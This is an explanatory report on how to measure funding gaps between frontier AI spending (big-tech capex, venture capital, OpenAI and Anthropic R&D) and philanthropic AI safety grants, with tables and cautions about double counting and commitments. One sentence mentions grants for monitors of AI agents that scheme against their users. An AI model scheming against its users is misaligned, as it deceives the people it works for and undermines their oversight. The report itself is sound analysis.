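# Funding gaps between frontier AI, AI safety research, and AI for climate and drug discovery: how to measure and judge them

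## What is being compared, and in what units

Companies, governments and philanthropists all pay for work on artificial intelligence. Most of the money goes to general-purpose systems, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, and to the data centres that run them. Much less goes to research on keeping such systems from doing serious harm, or to AI for particular problems such as finding drugs and running electricity grids. A funding gap, strictly speaking, is a measured difference in money between two kinds of work. Judging whether the smaller side should get more requires separate evidence.

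Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure (capex) in 2026, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Thirteen funders of AI safety work expect to give about $1.85 billion in the same year. That total is the sum of the estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by the grantmaking platform Manifund. At the top of the capex range, the four companies would spend about $400 on capex for every dollar of these grants.

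The division is correct, but the two figures are barely comparable. The capex pays for assets that will be used for years, and much of it has nothing to do with research. The grants exclude what companies and governments spend on safety themselves. The ratio also depends on which companies are counted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, and arrives at up to $828 billion. That raises the ratio to nearly 450 with no change in AI safety funding.

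### Three groups of work, and where they blur

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. Most of that work is capabilities work, which is research, engineering and computing meant to enable AI systems to do more.

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and tends to do), interpretability (studying a model's internals to work out how it arrives at its outputs) and governance (the rules and institutions around advanced AI).

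A domain application is AI built or adapted for one field, such as drug discovery or grid management.

These definitions all depend on the purpose of spending, but accounts record payments, and one payment can have two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions is an example. After its first round of training, a language model only continues the text it receives. Further training, often on human ratings of its answers, gets it to do what a user asks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes alignment research as the study of how to build AI that "follows human intent", and by that description instruction training looks like safety work. But it also makes the model worth paying for, and a company with no worries about harm would do it anyway. A sensible rule is to count routine instruction training as frontier AI, and to count research on whether such methods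 will still work on more capable systems as safety. Counting all instruction training as safety would produce a much smaller gap from the same spending figures.

Securing model weights raises the same difficulty. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Securing them prevents harm, but it also protects an expensive asset. One could count what a company spends on guarding its own weights as frontier AI funding, and research on protective methods that anyone can use as safety funding. The published figures don't always allow this split. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, gives a single sum of $351 million for 2025 that covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people).

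AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Its builder, Google DeepMind, also builds Gemini, Alphabet's general-purpose model, so AlphaFold would count as frontier AI if projects were classified by builder. It is better to classify it by use, as a domain application, because the question is which problems get attention. But Alphabet does not publish its capital spending for each model, so the frontier figure still includes spending on computing for biology even when AlphaFold is counted as a domain application.

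Safety and domain work also overlap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists grants for monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users and for a California Institute of Technology project that uses AI to detect protein-based biological threats. The second project is AI for biology, but it also defends against something advanced AI might help people make. It is probably best to write down the rule for classifying such projects before counting, then report the total with and without them to show whether the conclusion depends on the definition.

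### The kinds of money

Capex figures are the largest in this comparison and need the most care, because the spending buys assets that last for years. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, according to the company's remarks in Fitzgerald; the rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. Accountants spread the cost over those years and call each year's share depreciation. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) put the company's 2025 capex at $91.4 billion and its depreciation at $21.1 billion. Depreciation lags behind when spending is growing fast, so it isn't a more accurate measure than capex, but a comparison that used it would show less than a quarter of the capex figure.

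Capex also pays for things other than research. Alphabet's finance chief said on the same call that the new computing capacity would support model development at Google DeepMind, better products for users and advertisers, cloud customers, and side ventures. Asked later how he divides scarce computing among these, chief executive Sundar Pichai said in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that he starts with what DeepMind needs to train frontier models and then plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud. He did not say what share each receives. At Amazon, the cloud division AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of third-quarter capex in Fitzgerald's figures, so about a third went elsewhere in the business. Inference, the running of finished models for users, brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue, according to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, in Asianet Newsable's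 *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026). Revenue is an imperfect measure of how the machines are used, but it suggests that many of them are serving customers. Some of those customers may be drug companies or safety researchers, in which case the frontier figure includes some of the work it is being compared with.

Venture capital is money invested in young private companies in return for shares. Investors want a return, so they favour work that somebody will eventually buy. Newspapers often report a company's valuation next to the sum it raised, but only the sum raised is funding. The valuation is the price paid for a few shares applied to all of them. Double counting is easy here too. Waymo, the driverless-car company, announced a $16 billion round in early 2026, and its owner, Alphabet, supplied a significant portion, so adding that round to Alphabet's own investments would count some of the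 money twice.

Company research budgets pay for salaries, data and computing time. Listed companies publish a total for research and development but rarely divide it by topic, so spending on safety is hard to find. The total also includes depreciation on equipment that researchers use, so adding it to capital expenditure counts some hardware twice.

Funders who make grants receive no shares and no repayment. The grants in Manifund's digest range from $100 for an individual to $160 million for a single organisation. Funders also give money to other funders, which is called regranting. For example, Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants, and both appear in Manifund's table. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't change the overall picture much.

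Public budgets are the money that governments allot to agencies, universities and testing bodies. In practice, this money is mixed with corporate and philanthropic funding. The Alignment Project, UK AISI's £27 million research fund, is backed by public research bodies, companies including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and philanthropies. Private money also supports public work. Founders Pledge, a charity that makes and recommends grants, argues that the American, British and European bodies that test frontier models need outside expertise to carry out even their basic duties, and it has been making grants to fill the gap.

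Computing given in kind is the hardest to price. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The valuation is NVIDIA's own, and a supplier can price such a gift at what customers would pay, which may be well above what it costs to provide. Researchers also cannot pay salaries with it. Manifund mentions the gift but keeps it out of the table, which is defensible but means the table omits a real resource.

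### Promised or paid, yearly or in total

A commitment is money promised, often over several years, while a disbursement is money already paid out. The two amounts can differ widely, as they do at the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund, citing press reports, notes that by late September 2026 the foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes, approved over $750 million in grant agreements, and paid out nearly $200 million. An article could report any of these figures as what the foundation "gave".

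Multi-year grants also distort yearly figures. Kairos, which works to increase the number of people in AI safety, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. If the full amount is counted in the year of signing, that year's figure is doubled and the next year's is zero. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million to a safety fund over three to seven years, which is between about €7 million and €17 million a year. Coefficient Giving reports its safety giving as commitments, which were $168 million in 2024 and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed more in August 2026 alone than in all of 2025. The growth is surely real, but grantees will spend the money over a longer period than the yearly totals suggest.

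The opening ratio compares planned capex, most of which is spent during the year, with grants that are largely promises. Counting only grant money already paid out would probably shrink the denominator and make the gap look larger. Comparing promises on both sides would raise the numerator, because Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald, which is more than the combined 2026 capex of all four companies.

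Mixing flows with running totals causes similar confusion. A flow is an amount per period, such as grants in 2026; a running total adds up everything since some starting date. The four companies' lifetime capex has passed $2 trillion, and Manifund's Trace database has recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, with dated grants going back to 2007. These two totals and the two yearly figures give four possible ratios of capex to safety funding.

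| Dollars of capex per dollar of safety funding | Grants expected in 2026 ($1.85 billion) | Funding recorded in Trace ($3.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Capex planned for 2026 (up to $740 billion) | 400 | 211 |
| Lifetime capex (over $2 trillion) | over 1,080 | over 570 |

The figures of 211 and 1,080 are mistakes because each compares one year with many. The figures of 400 and 570 compare roughly similar periods, but they have all the other faults of the original pair.

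### Why private money may stop short

Suppose a research project would cost $10 million and bring $40 million of benefit, of which the company paying for it could collect $6 million through sales (these are invented numbers). The company would lose $4 million, so it declines, even though the project would leave society as a whole $30 million better off. The other $34 million of benefit is a spillover, meaning a benefit or harm of research that falls on people other than those who pay for it. Patents and secrecy let a company keep more of the benefit, but never all of it. When spillovers are harmful, private investors may fund too much research, for example if faster capabilities work puts risks on people who have no share in the profits. Formal models use this reasoning to estimate the right level of spending, but they have to assume the size of the spillover, which is usually what people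 dispute.

Safety research fits the pattern fairly well. A published method for catching a deceptive model helps every developer, including the funder's competitors, and it helps people who never buy an AI product. The funder still gets some of the benefit, because customers avoid systems that misbehave and accidents are expensive. The argument therefore implies that companies will spend something on safety research, but less than it is worth to everyone.

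The gap between frontier AI and safety research therefore differs in kind from the gap between frontier AI and domain applications. Safety research has few buyers, mainly the AI developers themselves, a handful of public bodies and some philanthropists, because nobody can sell a lower chance of catastrophe by the unit. Many buyers exist for medicines and energy, since health services and insurers pay for drugs that work and utilities will pay for software that saves fuel. These applications face their main difficulty in the years before any sale. Most drug candidates that enter human trials fail, and grid operators are slow to trust new software because a fault can cause a blackout. Climate work partly shares both problems, since a cut in emissions benefits people everywhere but the payer recovers that benefit only as far as a carbon price or subsidy allows.

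Low private investment in AI for drug discovery is some evidence against a shortfall, meaning a funding gap in which more money for the smaller side would do more good than the same money elsewhere. Investors may have judged, perhaps correctly, that trials are the bottleneck and that better prediction would not speed them up much. Low private spending on safety is much weaker evidence against a shortfall, because most of the benefit of safety research has no market price for investors to respond to. But low spending on safety doesn't show that more money would do good, since that depends on what the extra money would buy.

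The comparison has to start with a count of the funding on each side, with borderline cases listed. The next step is to match the counts so that both cover the same year, kind of spending and stage of payment. We cannot tell from a matched ratio whether the larger side draws people or money away from the smaller, so we then need to test whether the imbalance changes which research gets done. It is reasonable to ask whether the gap is a shortfall only after that test.

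## Counting the money spent on frontier AI

Counts of the money behind frontier AI in 2026 run from about $50 billion to $740 billion. The low figure is what OpenAI alone has committed to spend on computing this year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The high figure is the top of the range for capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Wide counts include warehouses and ordinary web hosting, while narrow ones miss developers such as Google DeepMind because the parent company includes their costs in its own accounts. A count that suits one question can be off by a factor of ten for another.

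### Capital expenditure

By Fitzgerald's tally, the four companies spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion of this. Adding the other three companies' figures gives Fitzgerald's total.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Plan for 2026 ($ billion) |
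|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | 720–740 |

By the end of September, the four companies had spent over $515 billion, roughly 70% of the annual figure. The rest is planned spending, which can change. In January, their plans for the year totaled a little over $640 billion. Totals also vary between sources. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* puts the same four companies' AI spending for the year $10 billion above the top of Fitzgerald's range.

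Leases make the totals less exact than they look. Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, but Amazon's plan of $220 billion covers only cash capex. Leasing can also keep AI construction out of a company's capex. Meta has a 20% stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its partners are therefore paying for about $33 billion of the construction.

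None of the four companies reports AI capex separately. Alphabet comes closest, saying that the vast majority of its third-quarter capex went on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. Excluding all of Amazon's capex outside AWS would remove $27.6 billion from its quarter and lower the four-company total to about $183 billion. This adjustment is rough because it leaves out AI spending in Amazon's retail business and still counts AWS spending on the many websites and databases that don't use AI. Amazon's management also told investors that customers who buy AI services go on to buy more ordinary computing and storage. Some spending on ordinary servers is therefore a result of AI, and any division between AI and non-AI capex is partly arbitrary.

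It is even harder to tell how much of the equipment is used for research and how much serves customers. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which published its accounts in October 2026 to prepare for a public share sale. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing bill in the first half of the year. That percentage can't be applied to the cloud companies' capex, because Anthropic builds models, whereas most cloud customers only run models that somebody else has built, and inference already brings in most of AWS's AI revenue. The share of capex that supports research is probably well below the research share of Anthropic's computing bill, but nobody outside the companies can put a number on it.

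Capex is the right measure for questions about physical resources, such as how fast computing capacity is growing or how much electricity it will need. It also shows the strain on the companies' finances. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, was $62.4 billion over the latest 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier, and they have borrowed record amounts. But capex is only a very loose upper limit on spending on frontier research.

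### Venture capital

Two official estimates of AI's share of venture capital in 2025 differ by a factor of about two. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, puts the share at 61% ($258.7 billion for AI firms out of a world total of $427.1 billion) in *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, puts it at "almost 30%" in *Energy innovation*.

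Most of the disagreement seems to be about what an AI firm is. According to the OECD's method note, *Preqin data*, a start-up qualifies if it makes all or part of an AI system, or if its products and services "rely significantly on AI systems". The OECD finds these firms through categories assigned by Preqin, a private data company, and an automated search of company descriptions for keywords such as "machine learning", "neural network", "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles". A start-up that sells software for predicting hospital admissions would count, and so would a driverless-car company. The IEA includes start-ups that develop foundation models (large models on which others build products) or make hardware, infrastructure or security systems specifically for AI. It excludes start-ups that apply AI models in other sectors, so the hospital software company would not count.

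We can test this explanation by building a narrow count from the OECD's own figures:

1. AI firms in the OECD's category for IT infrastructure and hosting raised $109.3 billion in 2025, or 26% of all venture capital.
2. Firms with the OECD's "generative AI" label, for systems that produce text, images or code, raised $35.3 billion, or 8%.
3. The two groups can overlap. If every generative firm also belonged to the infrastructure category, the combined share would be 26%. If none did, it would be 34%.

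The IEA's figure falls inside that range, so the definition could explain the whole difference. But the match may be partly luck. The OECD's infrastructure category may not contain the same firms as the IEA's, and some AI security companies are probably in a separate OECD category for digital security.

The IEA also used different commercial databases, Crunchbase and Cleantech Group, and each database has its own rules about which deals to record. The OECD removes mergers and sales of existing shares between investors, since that money never reaches the start-up. Preqin adds some deals late, particularly small ones, so the OECD's figure for 2025 may change. But these differences explain little of the gap between the two figures, because the narrow count above already accounts for most of it.

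The narrow definition is much better for comparing frontier AI with domain applications, because the broad one counts many domain applications as frontier AI. The OECD sorts its AI firms into 20 industries, one of which is healthcare, drugs and biotechnology. Comparing the $258.7 billion total with investment in AI for drug discovery would therefore count the drug discovery money on both sides.

The generative AI figure probably understates funding for developers of general-purpose models. The five largest AI deals of 2025 came to nearly $63 billion, far more than the $35.3 billion for all generative AI firms, so at least one of those deals must have gone to a firm not labeled as generative AI. Some of the unlabeled firms may have had nothing to do with generative AI, but the label depends on phrases such as "text generation" and "chat gpt" in a company's description, so it could miss a developer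 that describes its work in other words.

A few companies dominate the totals. Deals above $100 million made up about 73% of AI venture capital in 2025, although the median deal was only $5 million. One large round can therefore change a year's figure. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 (Jacobs, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*), and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). Those two rounds add up to $187 billion, or 72% of the OECD's figure for all AI firms in 2025. The 2026 total will almost certainly be higher, mostly because of these two companies.

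The announced size of a funding round needs checking because it can include money promised earlier. Anthropic's $65 billion round includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to the announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund. A database built from press announcements could record the $15 billion once when the companies promised it and again when the round closed.

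The amount a company has raised is also a poor measure of what it has spent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes figures showing that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. (An S-1 is the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public.)

Venture capital figures can instead understate AI funding once a developer lists on a stock exchange, because share sales to the public are not venture capital. Anthropic planned to offer up to $64.4 billion of shares, including some owned by existing shareholders, and to sell another $26 billion privately to business partners, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The offering was still pending on 17 November, the date of Anthropic's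 *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If it goes ahead, AI's share of venture capital could fall even as a leading developer raises more than ever.

Venture capital figures also leave out what established companies and governments invest internally. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment within the European Union may have reached €294 billion in 2023, more than twice that year's AI venture capital worldwide. Venture capital figures are most useful for studying what investors expect to be profitable and whether start-ups in different fields are competing for the same money.

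### What the developers themselves spend

Developers' spending on their own research and development (R&D) is the closest match for comparison with safety research. OpenAI has not published its accounts, but *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, by the journalist Zitron (2026), reported on audited documents that he says the *Financial Times* verified independently. According to figures given by Jacobs, OpenAI's R&D expense rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, when it made up 56% of the company's costs. Another $7.5 billion was cost of revenue, mainly the expense of running models for users, and $5.73 billion went on sales and marketing.

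More than half of the R&D money, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, which rents computing to OpenAI. The rest presumably covers staff, data and other suppliers. The R&D total also includes whatever OpenAI spends on its own safety research, so it slightly overstates spending on capabilities.

OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that paid for final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. The other 90% went on experiments at different scales, generating artificial training data and basic research. Epoch started from press reports of OpenAI's total computing costs, then estimated the cost of the final run for each model released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, leaving out the trial runs that prepare for it. OpenAI owned very little computing of its own at the time, so its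 cloud bills cover nearly everything it used.

OpenAI's accounts, which surfaced later, fit the estimate fairly well. R&D computing of $5 billion would be 64% of the $7.81 billion R&D expense for 2024, leaving a plausible $2.8 billion for everything else. The cost of revenue that year was $2.65 billion. If that is close to what OpenAI spent on serving users, it spent almost twice as much on computing for research as on serving. For 2025, Epoch AI projected about $9 billion of R&D computing. The R&D payments to Microsoft alone exceeded that, so the projection was probably a little low.

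People often quote the price of a final training run as the cost of building a model. For OpenAI in 2024, that would have meant reporting $500 million instead of $7.81 billion, an error of more than fifteenfold. The lower figure is still useful because it is closer to what a competitor would pay if it already knew which methods worked.

Anthropic's IPO filing covers more recent spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* splits the total computing bill by subtracting what Anthropic reports for serving customers and the most it could have spent on free access to Claude. The rest must have gone to training, research or internal use.

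| Anthropic's computing costs ($ billion) | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Total | 2.33 | 8.95 |

At least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, up from about 50% a year earlier. This doesn't show how much went on research alone, because internal use covers any work that staff do with Claude, including work unrelated to research. Anthropic also treats its computing as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides it. The company couldn't get enough computing to meet customer demand, so the share spent on serving customers might have been larger if it had.

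The net losses in these accounts also include large amounts that the companies did not spend. OpenAI's net loss of about $38.5 billion in 2025 includes a large one-off charge from its conversion into a for-profit company. About $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 came from a rise in the company's valuation, which made its convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) more valuable to their holders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

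Operating costs are a better measure, but they can still mislead. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which implies costs of roughly $17.5 billion. Those costs include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and $5.0 billion for computing rented at short notice, which the company says costs significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic's spending therefore grew faster than the amount of computing it could use.

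OpenAI's costs are also growing quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports revenue of $5.7 billion and an operating loss of $9.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, which imply costs of $15 billion, compared with $34 billion for all of 2025. OpenAI used only $3.7 billion of cash in the quarter, partly because more than $2.3 billion of its costs was pay in shares, which is a cost to the owners but takes no cash. The $50 billion commitment for computing in 2026 is roughly triple the 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. This agrees with the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, according to Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*.

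Anthropic's $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, is the largest number in any of these documents and the least suitable for a yearly comparison. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest stretches out to 2045. Anthropic can also leave some contracts early. Its agreement to rent computing from SpaceX's AI business is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in early 2027.

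The best single total for frontier AI would be the sum of the developers' research spending, but it can't be calculated from the published accounts. Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Depending on how much of the $12.65 billion was for research, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined R&D spending was between $19.2 billion, which is OpenAI's R&D alone, and $31.8 billion. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would add a good deal more, but their research costs are combined with those of much larger businesses.

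### The same money in several counts

Adding capex, venture capital and developers' spending together to get around these omissions would count a lot of money more than once, because the companies pay each other. According to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*, Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Amazon then buys chips and data centres so it can rent out computing.

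Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic's May round. Anthropic could spend all of it on renting computing from AWS, and Amazon could then use the rent to buy chips.

| Payment | Count in which it appears | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys shares in Anthropic | Venture capital | 5 |
| Anthropic rents computing from Amazon | Developers' spending | 5 |
| Amazon buys chips | Capex | 5 |
| Sum of the three counts | | 15 |

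These transactions produce only $5 billion of chips. An accountant would check this by treating Amazon and Anthropic as one company, so that the payments between them cancel out and only the $5 billion paid to the chip maker remains. Also counting the chip maker's sales as AI spending would bring the sum to $20 billion.

In practice, Amazon's capex and Anthropic's computing bill overlap only partially in any one year. Amazon has to buy chips before it can rent them out, and it recovers the cost over several years. If the chips last six years, as Alphabet's servers generally do, $5 billion worth depreciates by about $830 million a year. The rent also covers electricity, staff and profit.

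Anthropic's customers, rather than its investors, were in effect paying for its computing in the first half of 2026. The company's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion over those six months, as thezvi notes, and it still had most of the money it had ever raised. Adding the May funding round to the computing bill for that period would mostly count savings as spending, which is a different mistake from double counting but makes the total just as wrong. The computing bill overlaps with the cloud companies' capex regardless of who pays the bill.

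Other companies are part of similar loops. Google also invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and the partners in the planned $26 billion share sale include the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom. SpaceX rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google, so its capex overlaps with what they pay it. Commitments can also overlap. Anthropic has promised to pay Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion, and some of Alphabet's purchase commitments may be for machines that will fulfil that contract.

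The safest approach is to count all spending at one point in the chain. Capex can be added across the four companies because each buys its own assets, and R&D expenses can be added across developers as long as none pays another for research. The measures below should not be added to one another.

| Measure | Size | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion planned for 2026 | Growth of computing capacity and the demand for chips and electricity |
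| Venture capital for all AI firms (OECD) | $258.7 billion in 2025 | Investors' interest in any company that makes or relies on AI |
| Venture capital for AI models and infrastructure (IEA) | Almost 30% of all venture capital in 2025; about $109–145 billion if rebuilt from OECD data | Competition for capital between general-purpose AI and other fields |
| A developer's purchase commitments | $900.9 billion at Anthropic, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 | Future obligations, not yearly spending |
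| A developer's total costs | About $34 billion at OpenAI in 2025 | The full cost of running a frontier AI company |
| A developer's R&D expense | $19.2 billion at OpenAI in 2025 | Comparison with spending on safety research |
| Computing for research | About $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024; up to $5.9 billion or somewhat more at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, including internal use | How developers divide computing between research and customers |
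| Final training runs | About $0.5 billion at OpenAI in 2024 | The cost to a competitor that already knows which methods work |

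## Counting philanthropic money for AI safety research

Philanthropic funders committed roughly $500–600 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to commit about $1.55–1.9 billion in 2026. Neither figure includes spending by governments or AI companies. Safety grants are easier to count than DeepMind's research costs, which nobody outside Google can separate from the rest of the company's. The grants come from a short list of funders, most of which publish something about their giving, so we can build the total one funder at a time and see how far off each figure might be.

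The best starting point is the funder bulletin that Manifund updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses, but explains in its notes where they come from.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
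| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a web page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
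| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Ten months of grants, scaled up to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | €50 million pledge, spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Ten months of grants, scaled up to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Mostly money left in the fund it replaced |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving makes up 72% of the 2025 sum and 54% of the 2026 sum, so its row needs the most checking. The sums also treat dashes as zeros, which can leave out real grants. Astralis gave more than $30 million to over 15 grantees in its first 18 months, and probably gave some of it in 2025. The foundation behind the GTR fund has supported safety groups since 2023 but publishes no totals.

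### Money that appears in two rows

Because of regranting, the same dollar can appear in two rows of the table. Manifund's introduction mentions the first two cases below, and its profiles of individual funders point to two more.

- Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact belongs to 2025, but BlueDot made nearly all its own grants in 2026. Neither year's sum contains that money twice, but adding the two years together would count some of it again. Coefficient made a further grant in September 2026, when BlueDot took over its career-transition programme, so there may be some overlap within 2026 as well.
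- AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund's platform. These came to $1.75 million in 2025 and $2.77 million in the first ten months of 2026.
- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it. LTFF put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, where donors pool money and part-time evaluators recommend grants.
- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving. He also provided $29 million for SFF's 2026 round and about $5 million for Lightcone Commons. It is unclear whether Coefficient's $1 billion includes these gifts.

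Removing all of BlueDot's $11 million and every other possible overlap would cut the 2026 sum by about $50 million, or less than 3%. That supports Manifund's view that overlaps matter little. The only clear overlap in the 2025 sum is the AISTOF grants, which make up 0.3% of it.

The general remedy is to count money either when it leaves the original donor or when it reaches the people who do the work. Counting at the donor is usually easier. BlueDot also runs training courses, so a count that included BlueDot's grants but left out Coefficient's $25.6 million grant would miss the money spent on teaching. But dropping a regranter's row is correct only if its money came from funders already in the table. BlueDot has raised $71 million, and any of it that came from donors not in the table should stay in the count.

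### Coefficient Giving's five totals for 2025

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has at least five published totals for 2025. The smallest and largest below come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

| Total for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $157 million | Technical AI safety |
| $324.3 million | The Navigating Transformative AI Fund, in the public grants database |
| $351 million | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, by Coefficient's own count |
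| $409.3 million | The Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities funds, in the public grants database |
| Over $1 billion | All causes, including global health and farm animal welfare |

Most of the differences are due to scope. The technical figure is the closest match for a developer's R&D expense, and it is less than half the $351 million. Manifund uses the $409.3 million figure, which is probably too high for AI safety because it includes the second fund. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes that fund as supporting work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. The fund's $85.0 million for 2025 may therefore include projects on other risks and grants to strengthen the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

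Leaving out the second fund would make the total too low. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* reproduces the text of a $2.3 million grant for two fellowship programmes on reducing risks from advanced AI. Coefficient filed it under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a search by AI label would miss it. Coefficient's figure of $351 million is $26.7 million higher than the AI fund's total. If the entire difference came from the second fund, about 31% of that fund's money would have gone to AI safety. That share is plausible, but the $351 million may leave out some policy grants that the AI fund includes, and the share would then be higher.

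Unpublished grants also explain some of the difference. The CEO's letter mentions more than 200 technical safety grants, but the database lists only 189 grants for the whole AI fund in 2025. If all the grants in the letter date from that year, at least a dozen are either missing from the database or listed outside the AI fund. The gap is much larger in 2026. According to Manifund, the database omits grants of $160 million to Resolution (a new alignment research organisation), more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety. Together they total at least $240 million, about as much as everything the database lists for the AI fund in 2026.

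Some funders leave grants out of their public records at the recipient's request. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that LTFF had paid out $12.16 million over the period it covered, and that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked for their grants not to be reported publicly. LTFF's public database lists $30.6 million in grants over the fund's lifetime, while the fund's chart shows $35.5 million, so a count based on the database alone would miss about 14% of the money.

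Published totals for past years also change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient's second fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Late publication can only raise a total, so Manifund infers that Coefficient also changes the dates or categories of some grants. Anyone quoting the database should give the date they accessed it.

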